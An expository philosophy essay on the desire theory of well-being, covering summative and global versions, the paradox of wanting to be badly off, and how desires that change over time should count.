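# The desire theory of well-being: its coherence as a long-run goal and its treatment of direct pleasure

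## What the desire theory says

According to the desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants, and badly to the extent that she does not. Philosophers also call the theory desire satisfactionism or preferentism. It is one of three standard theories of well-being, and economists who measure people's welfare by their preferences usually assume some form of it.

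There are two doubts about the desire theory. First, people's desires conflict, change and can be manipulated, so it is not obvious that getting what one wants makes sense as a lifelong aim. Second, a person might be able to get a great deal of satisfaction easily, from a machine, an electrode, a drug or an operation that changes her desires. If the theory implies that she should do this, many people will think the theory is wrong.

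### Well-being and three theories of it

Well-being is whatever is good in itself for the person whose life it is. The phrase "for the person" separates well-being from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for the painting*. Likewise, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but that doesn't settle whether giving was good for the giver.

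The phrase "in itself" separates well-being from its causes. Chris Heathwood (2005) points out in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that money, sunshine and an education are good for most people because of what they lead to. A self-help book that recommends a healthy marriage and a job one loves is also about causes, and its advice fits nearly any theory of well-being. The theories disagree about what being well off consists in. Heathwood also warns that we rank lives by other measures, such as moral virtue, achievement, dignity and how good a story they would make. A life we would never choose may rank low on one of these without being bad for the person who has it, which matters for the stranger cases discussed later.

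Since Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. They differ in what they count as good or bad for someone like Ana, who has close friends, has published a novel that nobody reads, and feels low most days. According to hedonism, well-being consists only in the balance of pleasure over pain, so Ana's low moods make her life worse and her friends help only insofar as they cheer her up. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge or achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them, so Ana's friendships (and perhaps her novel) are good for her even if she is indifferent to them. A desire theorist cannot judge how well Ana's life is going without knowing what she wants.

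In practice, hedonists and desire theorists often agree about what is good for someone. Both can hold that a good mood would be good for Ana, the hedonist because it is pleasant and the desire theorist because she wants it.

For much of its long history, the desire theory was mainly an object of criticism. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, by Heathwood, begins that history with Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles argues that a man who wants to live truly should let his desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all, and Socrates argues against him. Thomas Hobbes was more sympathetic, writing in 1651 that whatever a man desires is what he, for his part, calls good. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, gave the theory what may be its first thorough discussion. He thought it was more plausible if it appealed to what a person would desire given a perfect forecast of how getting it would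 turn out, but he did not accept even that version. John Rawls took up the idea in 1971, identifying a person's good with the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

### Adding up desires

A desire is satisfied if what the person wants is the case and frustrated if it is not, regardless of what the person feels or believes. Suppose a man wants his friends not to deceive him, but they deceive him and he never finds out. His desire is frustrated even if he feels content.

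The simplest way to get from single desires to a whole life is to add. Parfit calls a theory of this kind summative. Each satisfied desire gets a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative one, and the size of the number depends on how strong the desire is:

W = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

Here W is the person's well-being, s is the strength of each desire, and v is +1 if that desire is satisfied and −1 if it is frustrated. Suppose Ana wants three things, with the illustrative strengths below. A real person would have thousands of desires.

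| What Ana wants | Strength | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real friendships | 8 | satisfied | +8 |
| Readers for her book | 6 | frustrated | −6 |
| To feel good | 5 | frustrated | −5 |
| **Total** | | | **−3** |

Heathwood ties a desire's strength to its place in the person's overall ranking of what she prefers. As a rough guide only, he suggests thinking of what she would pay to have it satisfied. Strength need not be felt as intensity. Heathwood, for example, wanted to take a walk at noon more than many other things he could have done, but he felt no pang of longing. Desire theorists disagree about whether how long someone has had a desire should also affect its weight, and the formula above leaves duration out.

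The summative version also needs facts about *how much* more Ana wants one thing than another, because a ranking alone doesn't determine the total. If the strengths of her desires were 12, 6 and 5, their order would be the same as before, but her total would be +1 instead of −3. Given such facts, Parfit notes, the choice of unit makes no difference, because doubling every number doubles every total and doesn't change how lives compare.

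Ana would do better if her book found readers, which would turn −6 into +6 and raise her total from −3 to +9. But she would also do better if she stopped wanting readers, because the −6 would drop out and her total would rise to +3, even with the book still unread. And if she instead picked up a new desire of strength 4 and satisfied it at once, her total would rise from −3 to +1. Nothing in the formula makes it better to change the world than to change the desires, which is why shortcuts are a problem for this theory.

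### Which desires count

Desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. The snow falls, but she has to cancel the trip. Heathwood observes that the snow did her no good, although she got what she wanted. Counting only intrinsic desires also prevents double counting. If Ana wants a publicist only to get readers, hiring one should not add to her total beyond what the readers add.

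The restriction may exclude some satisfied desires that seem to benefit a person. A father hopes to see straight As on his son's report card, and he does. This seems good for the father, yet his desire may well have been only instrumental, a wish for what good marks lead to. A desire theorist can answer that some further desire was also satisfied, such as that his son flourish, but that depends on what else the father wants and on how things go for the son.

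Philosophers also disagree about desires for things far removed from the person's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never sees him again or learns of it. Parfit finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, and he prefers to count only desires about one's own life. On this view, an exile who merely hopes that his children are doing well is not worse off if an avalanche kills one of them without his knowing. But if he tried hard to be a good parent, and his children's lives go badly because of his mistakes, he has failed at something he wanted for his own life, and he is worse off although he will never hear of it.

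Heathwood thinks the restriction excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and it is hard to believe that a win doesn't benefit them just because the desire was about the team. This looks right, and it suggests that the stranger case troubles people more because Parfit never hears of the recovery than because the desire was about someone else. All three things on Ana's list are about her own life, so her total is the same with or without the restriction.

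### Desires about a whole life

Parfit did not accept the summative version. He thought it more plausible to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it. On the global version, the best life for a person is the one she most wants to lead, and one does not find it by adding up what happened each day.

Suppose that Ana could have become an accountant. She would have had the same friends, felt good, and never wanted readers, for a total of 8 + 5 = +13. Suppose also that, whichever life she had led, she would prefer the writer's life as a whole. She would then have been much better off as an accountant on the summative version, but she is better off as a writer on the global version.

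One of Parfit's arguments compares fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love with a life that is never more than barely worth living but lasts as long as one likes. If each of the fifty years is worth 1,000 units, they total 50,000, and a drab life worth one unit a year exceeds that total after fifty thousand years. Parfit does not believe that the drab life would be better for him, however long it lasted, and he thinks it likely that, whichever of the two he led, he would prefer the fifty good years as a whole life. Another of his arguments, about an addictive drug, is a stronger objection to adding up value in this way because it does not need enormous numbers.

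The global version has problems too. Some people never form a view about their lives as a whole, and animals presumably cannot, yet their lives can still go well or badly. The version also has trouble with sacrifice. Heathwood discusses a case of Mark Overvold's in which a father gives up his life so that the insurance money will pay for his four sons to go to college. The father knows what each choice would bring and prefers the one that helps his sons. On the global version, the best life for him is the one he most prefers, which absurdly implies that he has given up nothing. Adding up satisfied desires gives the right answer, that he did sacrifice something, because the long life he turned down would have contained far more of them.

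When people rank whole lives, they consider more than their own good. This seems to be common sense about sacrifice, and it is a reason not to let a person's ranking settle what is good for her.

### Why people accept the theory

The most influential argument for the theory comes from Peter Railton. He wrote in 1986 that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. To deny this, he argued, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo quotes and examines the passage in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*. If a woman's job feels tedious and meaningless, her family manipulates her and her religion only shames her, it would be strange to insist that work, family and religion are good for her in themselves. The desire theory seems to rule this out,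 since it holds that nothing is good for her in itself unless she wants it. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) puts this first among the theory's attractions in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*.

How much the argument proves depends on how one reads Railton. On a strict reading, something is good for a person only if she values that very thing. Fanciullo argues this is too strong. Infants, cats and dogs probably do not value anything, but things can surely be good for them. And someone who spent her whole life enjoying herself, without ever valuing enjoyment, would seem to be at least somewhat better off than someone who spent it staring at a wall. He prefers a weaker requirement, that the person have some positive feeling connected with the thing, and he thinks hedonists and objective-list theorists should accept it too.

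If Fanciullo is right, Railton's thought counts against any theory on which something can be good for a person even if it does not engage her at all, but it does not support the desire theory in particular. It may even be a problem for the desire theory, because a person's desire can be satisfied without her ever knowing, and it is not clear how a success she never hears of could engage her.

Economics also lends support to the desire theory. Arthur Pigou, an early welfare economist, believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. But he needed something he could measure, so he used what people would pay, which reflects their desires. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. Decision theorists did the same. In 1926, Frank Ramsey stipulated that he would call the things a person ultimately desires "goods".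 This connection is useful because choices between gambles can reveal the strength of a preference as well as its direction. If someone is indifferent between getting one thing for certain and an even chance of getting another or nothing, then on the usual theory she wants the second thing twice as much as the first.

Pigou turned to desires because he could measure them. This explains the theory's popularity better than it supports its truth, since a convenient measure of welfare may not be what welfare is. Mariqueo-Russell, who defends the theory, concedes that its practicality is perhaps no reason to think it correct.

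The strongest argument for the desire theory seems to be that people want things other than pleasure, and it is hard to tell them they are mistaken about their own good. Near the end of his life, Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Parfit, who takes the case from James Griffin, grants that euphoria is the more pleasant state, so a simple hedonist must conclude that Freud chose worse for himself. According to the desire theory, his life went better because it went as he preferred, which is what most people would want to say. The same thought explains why many people are reluctant to enter an experience machine, which would make them feel successful without being successful.

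Against objective list theories, Heathwood argues that the desire theory can explain why friendship and some understanding of the world seem good for everyone, since almost everyone wants them. The theories disagree only about the rare person who has no interest in them at all, and the view that friendship and understanding do her no good is at least as plausible as the view that they do.

Critics reply that this reverses the explanation, because Ana wants to write a good novel because she thinks good novels are worth writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Aristotle for this point and concludes that being desired is an implausible candidate for what makes things good. A desire theorist can accept that a good novel may be valuable in its own right, and that Ana may want to write one for that reason. But it does not follow that writing one is good *for Ana*. There are many worthwhile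 novels she has no wish to write, and it is hard to see how writing them would benefit her. Her desire to write this one is at least part of why writing it would be good for her.

### Coherence and shortcuts

The theory's coherence as a long-run goal depends on several things. At the least, the theory should never imply that a person is both well off and not well off at the same time. A man who wants only to be badly off is a problem for the theory, since getting his wish would seem to make him well off.

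The theory should also be well defined when desires change. Suppose that at thirty Ana wants readers, and that she gets them at sixty, when she no longer cares. The formula needs a rule for whether her old desire still counts, but it currently makes no reference to time. A theory could be consistent and still leave this question open.

Finally, pursuing the goal should not undermine it. Hedonists have long known a version of this problem, since a person who keeps checking how much pleasure she is getting from a book will not get much from it. Under the desire theory, someone who sets out to raise her total may find it easier to get rid of her unsatisfied desires than to satisfy them. She might then do very well by the formula but lose everything she wanted when she started.

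The shortcuts are the hardest cases for this last demand, and each alters something different. Robert Nozick's experience machine gives a person any experiences she likes while cutting her off from the real world. Electrical stimulation of the brain activates the reward system directly, without the food, company or success that would normally activate it. An addictive drug of the kind Parfit imagines adds one strong desire and the means to satisfy it every morning. Forrester's desire machine changes all of a person's desires so that she wants everything that actually happens.

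## Whether the theory contradicts itself

People sometimes want their lives to go badly, out of guilt or self-loathing. Such a desire is often merely odd for the desire theory, but in some cases it leads to a contradiction.

### The guilty man

Kraut argued in *Desire and the Human Good* (1994) that desire theories are too accepting of whatever desires people happen to have. He describes a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he wants to be badly off. The man takes a hard, boring and insignificant job, and it makes him miserable. The job is plainly bad for him even though he wants it, so the case looks like a counterexample to the theory.

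Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, replies that the theory gives the right answer here. Getting his wish counts in the man's favour, but his boredom counts against him. To be bored is to want to be doing something else, so a boring day is full of frustrated desires. Suppose these frustrations add up to −12 and his wish to be badly off has a strength of 5. His total is then −12 + 5 = −7, so he is badly off, as he wished, and the job is bad for him overall.

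No contradiction arises, because the man's wish to be badly off must be satisfied. If it were frustrated, his total would be −17, so he would be badly off, as he wished. Heathwood adds that the satisfaction of such a wish "must, of necessity, count for less" than the frustrations, since otherwise the man would not be badly off.

### A stronger wish

But the wish to be badly off might be stronger than everything on the other side. Fred Feldman raised this problem in print in 2004, and Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, gives it a simple form. Epimenides has just two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants, with strength 10, that his life go badly. Counting a life as going badly when its total is below zero, there are two possibilities:

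1. Suppose Epimenides is badly off. Then his second desire is satisfied, and his total is 10 − 5 = +5. So he is not badly off.
2. Suppose he is not badly off. Then his second desire is frustrated, and his total is −10 − 5 = −15. So he is badly off.

He is badly off if and only if he isn't.

The contradiction can also arise for someone with more desires than Epimenides, who has only two. Let *r* be the total from all of a person's other desires, and *s* the strength of her wish to be badly off. She can consistently be badly off only if *r* + *s* is below zero, and she can consistently avoid being badly off only if *r* − *s* is zero or more. When *r* is closer to zero than *s* is, she can do neither. The guilty man avoids the contradiction because his other desires total −12, which is below −5. Ana, the novelist whose desires came to −3, would face it if she also wanted, with strength 5, to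 be badly off. Her total would be +2 if she were badly off and −8 if she were not, but being badly off requires a total below zero.

Saying that the satisfaction must count for less than the frustrations doesn't help, because it only describes what a consistent case would look like. The strengths of the desires make it true in the guilty man's case but false in Epimenides's. If Epimenides's wish, when satisfied, counted for less than 5 despite its strength of 10, he would be badly off without contradiction. But the theory weights satisfactions by strength, and nothing in it explains the discount or fixes its size. His total would be −1 if the satisfaction counted for 4, and −4 if it counted for 1. Heathwood doesn't rely on this remark here. He raises the numerical problem himself and answers it differently.

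### Is this a problem for everyone?

Heathwood answers that the paradox comes from desire itself, and that the theory of well-being faces it only because it relies on desire. Suppose a man has 6 units of frustration and also wants, with strength 10, to have more frustration than satisfaction overall. If he does have more frustration, this desire is satisfied and his balance rises to +4, which means he has more satisfaction. If he doesn't, the desire is frustrated, which means he has more frustration after all. The argument doesn't involve well-being, so hedonists have to deal with it too. It resembles the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" is true if and only if it is false. Heathwood expects that whatever solves the paradox about desire will also solve the one about well-being.

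Suppose the solution is that nobody in Epimenides' position can really want his desires to be mostly frustrated. Bradley points out that a hedonist can accept this and still allow that Epimenides wants his life to go badly, because for a hedonist a bad life is one with more pain than pleasure, which he can want without paradox. The desire theorist has to say that Epimenides can't want his life to go badly, a difficulty that the hedonist avoids. Bradley also doubts that the comparison with the liar paradox will help, because there is obviously something wrong with the liar sentence, whereas "my life is going badly" seems a perfectly good thing to believe or want.

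Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, makes the best case he can for denying that Epimenides has his second wish. On one account of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring about some possible outcomes rather than others. If the desire theory is true, there is no consistent way to sort outcomes into those where Epimenides gets his second wish and those where he doesn't. So he has no such wish, even if he sincerely says he does. His behaviour must come from some other desire, such as a desire that none of his ordinary desires be satisfied.

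Skow doesn't find this convincing in the end. Someone might want salty peanuts with strength 20 and be eating them, while also wanting, with strength 10, to be badly off. His total is +10, and there is no contradiction. But as he eats, he wants the peanuts less, and once the strength of that desire falls below 10, the contradiction appears. To avoid it, he would have to stop wanting to be badly off at that moment, although as far as he can tell only his appetite has changed. A desire theorist could instead deny that anyone ever wants to be badly off. But that is hard to say of a self-loathing man in a bar who knows what well-being is and wants his own to be negative.

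The problem also arises between two people. In another of Skow's cases, Al wants only that Beth be well off, and Beth wants only that Al be badly off. If Al is well off, his desire is satisfied, so Beth is well off. But then her desire is satisfied too, so Al is badly off. If Al is badly off, Beth's desire is satisfied, so she is well off. But then Al's desire is satisfied, so he is well off. Both desires are quite ordinary, and it would be strange if two people could not have them at the same time.

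Jerzak (2018), in *Paradoxical Desires*, gives a similar example. Mal wants most of all that Ben not get what he most wants, and Ben wants most of all that Mal get what she most wants. It seems implausible to deny that Mal has this desire. Suppose she swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications. The natural explanation is that she wants to thwart him, whatever his goal. Nobody would doubt this if Ben's strongest desire were that a friend get a job. If Ben then forgets the friend and comes to want most that Mal get what she most wants, it is hard to believe that this removes her desire when nothing about her has changed.

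### Leaving some desires out

If people can have these desires, a desire theorist might refuse to count them. She could exclude desires about one's life as a whole, but this would leave Parfit's global version with nothing to count, and it doesn't remove the paradox. Bradley imagines a two-day life with one desire each day. On Tuesday the person wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to go well. Neither desire is about his whole life, yet Tuesday goes well if and only if it doesn't. Excluding all desires about one's *own* well-being would deal with this case and with Epimenides, but not with Al and Beth.

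A ban on all desires about desires, or about anyone's well-being, would exclude too much. A smoker may want to be rid of her desire to smoke, and if she succeeds, a desire theorist should surely count that as good for her. Bradley also imagines someone who reads a lot of Epicurus, rids herself of most of her desires, and then wishes she had some of them back. The only obvious reason to ignore her wish is that doing so avoids a paradox.

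Counting only rational or morally decent desires would not exclude every desire to be badly off, because such a desire can be decent. Bradley's example is Jeff, who has done terrible things and, in his better moments, wants to suffer for them. We would probably think more of him for it. The same contradiction can arise even if Jeff wants to suffer only for the sake of justice. His desire to suffer is then not intrinsic and doesn't count, but his desire for justice is intrinsic, and it produces the contradiction if justice requires that his life go badly.

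A later paradox makes exclusion look even harder. Dale Dorsey's theory bases well-being on what a person coherently judges to be good for her, rather than on what she desires. It handles Epimenides easily, since it is incoherent to judge that something is good for you because it is bad for you. But Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, describes a man called Pythagoras who dislikes the number ten. He keeps a small stamp collection and won't live in a house numbered above ten. Over his life, exactly nine of his judgements about his own good are satisfied, and the rest of his life balances out at zero. He also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of these judgements were satisfied. If this judgement is satisfied, it is the tenth, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, there are only nine, so it is.

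The same thing happens if we replace his judgements with desires. Pythagoras does not want to be badly off, and his wish would cause no trouble if eight of the others had come true. Davies considers excluding attitudes like his whenever they risk a paradox, but thinks this needs some motive besides avoiding the paradox. But the case gives some support to Heathwood. Even a hedonist has to admit there is a puzzle about whether Pythagoras gets his wish, though she can say the puzzle has nothing to do with how well off he is.

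### Partial satisfaction

Skow's own solution accepts that people can want to be badly off and changes the theory instead. The contradiction assumes that a desire is either completely satisfied or completely frustrated. Skow lets satisfaction come in degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to +1 for complete satisfaction, and multiplies the strength of each desire by its degree of satisfaction. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 may have got part of what he wanted.

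A wish to be badly off is then more satisfied the worse off one is. In the simplest version, a person's well-being at a time can range from −*M* to +*M*, and the degree to which the wish is satisfied falls in a straight line from +1 at the bottom to −1 at the top. If *W* is her well-being, the degree is −*W*/*M*. With *r* and *s* as before,

*W* = *r* − *s*(*W*/*M*), which gives *W* = *rM*/(*M* + *s*).

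For Epimenides, *r* is −5 and *s* is 10. If *M* is 40, *W* is −200/50 = −4, so he is badly off. His wish is satisfied to degree 4/40, or one tenth, so it contributes 1 point, and −5 + 1 = −4.

The straight line and the limit *M* make the sums easy, but Skow shows that the solution only requires the degree of satisfaction to change continuously as well-being changes, because a quantity that falls continuously while another rises must meet it somewhere. If the degree is zero when well-being is zero, Epimenides's total will always be between −5 and 0. Skow's solution therefore explains why the satisfaction counts for less than the frustration, which Heathwood's remark about the guilty man left unexplained.

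Skow's solution has drawbacks. He has no general account of what fixes the degree to which a desire is satisfied, or of how slow a marathon has to be before the result counts against the runner. He must also deny that anyone can have a "sharp cut-off" desire to be badly off, one that any total below zero satisfies completely and any other total doesn't satisfy at all. He doubts that we can tell by reflection whether our desires are like that, and his position is easier to accept than the claim that nobody can want to be badly off. Pythagoras is a harder case, because "fewer than ten" looks like a clear example of a sharp cut-off.

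Another option is to accept that some questions about satisfaction have no answer. Jerzak argues that Mal's desire is neither determinately satisfied nor determinately not satisfied. He therefore gives up the rule of classical logic that lets us conclude a supposition is false when it leads to a contradiction. This one change resolves both the liar paradox and the paradoxes of desire. If the same is true of Epimenides' desire, there is no fact about whether his life goes well or badly. This solution would also cover Pythagoras, so it is more general than Skow's, but it requires a change in logic, while Skow's requires only a change in the theory of desire.

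### What it means for someone with this goal

The paradox is a poor reason to abandon the desire theory for most of its rivals. Bradley shows that a similar paradox arises for any theory on which a person's well-being depends on whether the world matches her attitudes. For instance, if true beliefs are good for people, the problem arises when someone whose life is close to the borderline between going well and going badly believes that it is going badly. Simple hedonism avoids the problem because it holds that a pleasure's value doesn't depend on facts outside the pleasure. But for the same reason, simple hedonists have difficulty explaining what would be wrong with life in an experience machine.

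When a person uses the theory to decide what to do, wanting to be badly off matters less than one might expect. A life that satisfies this wish has a total below zero, so it is worse for her than any life with a total of zero or more. The guilty man would be better off in a pleasant job, even though it would frustrate his wish. Perhaps he ought to do penance anyway, but not for the sake of his own well-being.

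The difficulty comes when the options lie close to zero. Suppose Epimenides can still buy the apple, and his other desires come to +5 if he does and −5 if he doesn't. Both figures are closer to zero than 10 is, so the original formula gives no total for either option and doesn't settle whether he should buy the apple. On Skow's straight-line version the totals are +4 and −4, so he should buy it. In general, *rM*/(*M* + *s*) rises whenever *r* does, so a wish of fixed strength brings all his totals closer to zero but never changes their order.

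The more common wish to be well off causes the opposite problem. Skow mentions a person who has no other desire. If she is well off, her desire is satisfied, and if she is badly off, it is frustrated, so both answers are consistent and the theory gives no way to choose between them. Adding other desires doesn't always remove the ambiguity. If her other desires come to −5 and she wants to be well off with strength 10, her total could be +5 with that desire satisfied or −15 with it frustrated. Skow thinks there may be no fact about how well off such a person is, though he notes that anyone who wants to rank whole outcomes by the well-being in them would need a definite figure. Someone who only has to choose between options doesn't need one. She can set aside her wish about the total and compare the options by her other desires, and on that comparison she should buy the apple too.

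## Desires that change over time

Even someone with no desires about her own total well-being has to know which desires count toward it, and her desires change as she gets older. Richard Brandt defended a desire theory in 1979 but gave it up a few years later because of this problem. In a 1982 passage that Heathwood quotes, he objected that a person may now want something that she did not want before and that, if it happens, she will later wish had not happened. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) had already raised the problem for anyone who tries to live prudently. A prudent person serves her own conception of the good, but her conception at twenty may conflict radically with her conception at sixty.

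A person who wants to maximise something over her whole life needs a single quantity to maximise. She has no such quantity if the ranking of two options depends on which year's desires she uses to compare them.

### A fiftieth birthday

Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) illustrates Brandt's objection with a birthday party. A man has always wanted rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday. A week before the party his tastes change, and from then on he wants easy listening. Suppose, for illustration, that he wanted rock for thirty years with strength 5, and that for the next twenty years he wants the music at that party to have been easy listening, also with strength 5.

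If each desire counts for every year he has it, the wish for rock is worth 30 × 5 = 150 and the wish for easy listening 20 × 5 = 100. Playing rock would give him 150 − 100 = +50, and playing easy listening would give him −50. So it would be better for him to sit through music he no longer likes, which is hard to believe. Ignoring duration doesn't help much, because the two choices then come out equally good. If only the desires he has on the day count, easy listening is better for him.

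Heathwood shows that it is also a mistake to consult only a person's desires at the time of the choice. Suppose someone wants to play pushpin (a simple children's game) today, but from tomorrow he will want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently instead of poetry would satisfy his present desire, but it would be a poor way to benefit him. We can't assume that his desires would be stable if he were better informed, since fully informed people can change their minds too.

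### Getting what one wants when one wants it

R. M. Hare's answer in 1981 was to count only "now-for-now" and "then-for-then" preferences. A desire that a person has today counts if it is about today, and one that she has in ten years counts if it is about that time. Under Heathwood's similar concurrence requirement, a person benefits only if she has the desire when she gets its object. Both rules favour easy listening at the party. They also favour poetry, because decades of wanting poetry and having it outweigh one day without pushpin.

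Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, defends concurrence using Railton's idea that what is good for a person must appeal to her. Forrester argues that it must appeal to her when it benefits her, and that the size of the benefit should match the strength of her desire at that time. Someone who wanted to be an astronaut as a child but has since lost interest gains nothing by becoming one now, because the strength of his desire is now zero.

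Forrester also imagines someone who always gets what he wants at the wrong time. A man is alone all morning and wants company. At noon his friends arrive for the rest of the day, and he immediately wants to be alone. He never has what he wants while he wants it. It would be absurd to tell him that he had been doing well all day, even though one could say that both desires came true because he had company and solitude at some point.

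The concurrence requirement has a loophole. At thirty, the man with the birthday wants rock to be played at his party in twenty years. If it will be played, then it is arguably already true that it will be played, so he has the desire while its object is true. His thirty years of wanting rock would then count after all, and the comparison would again be 150 against 100. Forrester recognises that concurrence excludes such desires only if their objects can become true and stop being true, as "rock is playing" can. Heathwood also admits that concurrence is not perfectly clear when a desire is about another time. Hare's rule is safer because it depends on which time the desire is about.

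Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, defends a rule much like Hare's for whole periods of a life. He represents a person's attitudes in a grid. The rows are the periods in which she holds the attitudes, and the columns are the periods the attitudes are about. A positive number means she favours a period, and a negative number means she disfavours it.

| Her attitudes during | towards period 1 | towards period 2 | towards period 3 |
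|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Period 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Period 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If a period were better for her than another whenever she preferred it during both, there would be no best period. She prefers period 1 to period 2 during both of those periods, and likewise period 2 to period 3 and period 3 to period 1, so the ranking would be circular. Bykvist's own rule, diagonalism, measures how good a period is for her by how much she favours it while living through it. Those numbers are on the diagonal, and here they are all 2, so the three periods are equally good for her.

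Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, thinks that diagonalism leaves out attitudes that matter. She uses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who loves adventure in youth and quiet in old age, and supposes that this person lives adventurously when young and quietly when old. In youth, the person's attitude is +10 to the adventurous period and −5 to the quiet one. In old age, these attitudes are −3 and +7. The diagonal, which includes only her attitude to each period during that period, adds up to 17, but all four numbers add up to 9. Moreno asks why it should not affect the young woman's well-being if she really hates that she will end up living quietly.

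Moreno suspects that diagonalism seems right because we often misdescribe desires about other times. A young man who loves grapes may know that he will dislike them when he is old. When the idea of having grapes in old age appeals to him, he probably just wants some now and doesn't want his older self to eat them. Something similar may be true of many people who "want" rock at a party twenty years away. If they are only expressing their present taste, they never had the desire that was supposed to be worth 150.

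This seems a good explanation of many cases, but it can't explain all of them, because people do have plans for their later lives. Bykvist agrees that such desires matter. He imagines an author who finishes her greatest work and then falls into a coma, without any attitudes at all, before it is published. He thinks the publication makes her *life* better, although it doesn't make her better off at any time. But he doesn't say how much weight these desires should get compared with the ones on the diagonal. He suggests that it may depend on how long she had them, how they arose, how closely her earlier and later selves are connected, and how valuable the things she desired are. Until these weights are fixed, there is no definite total for her life.

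### Whether lost desires still count

Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that aren't could explain why some old desires matter and others don't. If a desire is conditional in this way, the person wants the thing only if she will still want it when the time comes. Heathwood gives the example of someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but is strongly averse to it when the day arrives. His old desire was presumably conditional, so he loses nothing by not jumping. Bykvist's desire to be honest in later life isn't conditional, because he wants to be honest even if he one day becomes dishonest and hates honesty.

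One could then exclude the conditional desires and count the rest. The philosopher H. E. Baber holds roughly this view, on which it is good for a person to satisfy her past unconditional desires about the present. An Oxford talk, *Past Desires and Well-being*, argues that desire theorists have to reject this view.

A case from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018 draft, published in 2019) suggests why they might want to. For years Blandine valued the emotional side of life above everything else and wanted to express it by playing in a band. She has now lost this desire and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, her friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place. If playing music was an ideal for her, her old desire may well have been unconditional, and she may have had it for far longer than she has cared about physics. The rule would then imply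 that joining the band would be better for her, even though that life no longer appeals to her. So Parfit's distinction doesn't solve the rock music problem, which arises again here.

Another option is to count all past desires, conditional or not. We can think of a person as a series of stages, each with its own desires. If the desires of her later stages affect her well-being, it seems arbitrary to ignore those of her earlier stages merely because those stages are over. But someone who accepts this has to explain what Blandine gains from the band, since she is no longer at the earlier stage.

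Dorsey answers that the benefit goes back in time. If Blandine joins the band, her life went better when she longed to be a musician than it otherwise would have. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, also argues that satisfying a past desire now can be good for a person by improving her past. This is not contradictory, since whether someone's hopes at thirty were well founded can also depend on what happens at fifty.

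If the benefit is retroactive, Blandine benefits earlier, but by just as much. In the birthday case, rock would improve thirty years of the man's past by 150, and his lifetime total would still be higher with rock than with easy listening. Heathwood suggests that in the skydiving case we may care only about present and future benefit. That may be true, but then we aren't concerned with well-being over a whole life.

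### Regret and wishes about death

So far it has seemed best to ignore desires about other times. Regret makes this harder to accept. Suppose the reluctant skydiver stays on the ground and spends the next ten years wishing he had jumped, whereas he would have been glad if he had. Heathwood thinks it was perhaps in his interest to force himself to jump. If we multiply a desire's strength by its duration in years, a later wish of strength 3 comes to 30 over ten years, while an aversion of strength 10 that lasted only for the day of the jump comes to less than 0.03. Hare's rule excludes the later wish because it is about the past.

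A defender of Hare can recover part of it. Regret usually feels bad, and while the man feels it, he wants not to feel bad. This desire is about the present, and it is frustrated every day he broods about the jump. Bykvist makes a similar point about taking pleasure in the past, which may be good for someone because he now cares about feeling that pleasure. But if the man calmly wishes that he had jumped, the rule gives this wish no weight. That doesn't seem very damaging, since it is much less obvious that he needed to force himself to jump to avoid a calm wish.

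Heathwood considers a compromise that counts desires about the present and the past but not desires about the future. On this view, the skydiver should jump, because his later regret at not jumping would count, and the man at the party should have easy listening. Heathwood explains the asymmetry by saying that a person can often be aware that a desire about the past or present is satisfied, but cannot yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future. If that is the reason, the real requirement may be that the person is aware of the satisfaction.

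Desires about what happens after one's death are the clearest test of all these rules. We generally respect people's wishes about their remains, and people don't make these wishes on the condition that they'll still have them, since they know they'll be dead. But we may respect them because we promised to, or because it would be disrespectful not to, rather than for the dead person's benefit. Hare's rule and Forrester's version of concurrence both imply that nothing that happens after a person's death can make her life better or worse. Forrester regards this as an advantage, because he thinks a benefit must occur at some time and the dead person no longer exists to receive it.

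Bykvist's example of an author in a coma challenges this assumption. If publishing her book can improve her life as a whole without improving any particular time in it, then a benefit need not occur at a particular time, and it is hard to see why it would matter if she had died instead of falling into a coma. Whether benefits must occur at particular times is probably the deepest disagreement in this debate. Someone who thinks of her life as a project will side with Bykvist, while someone who thinks of it as a series of times at which things go well or badly will find Forrester's view more natural.

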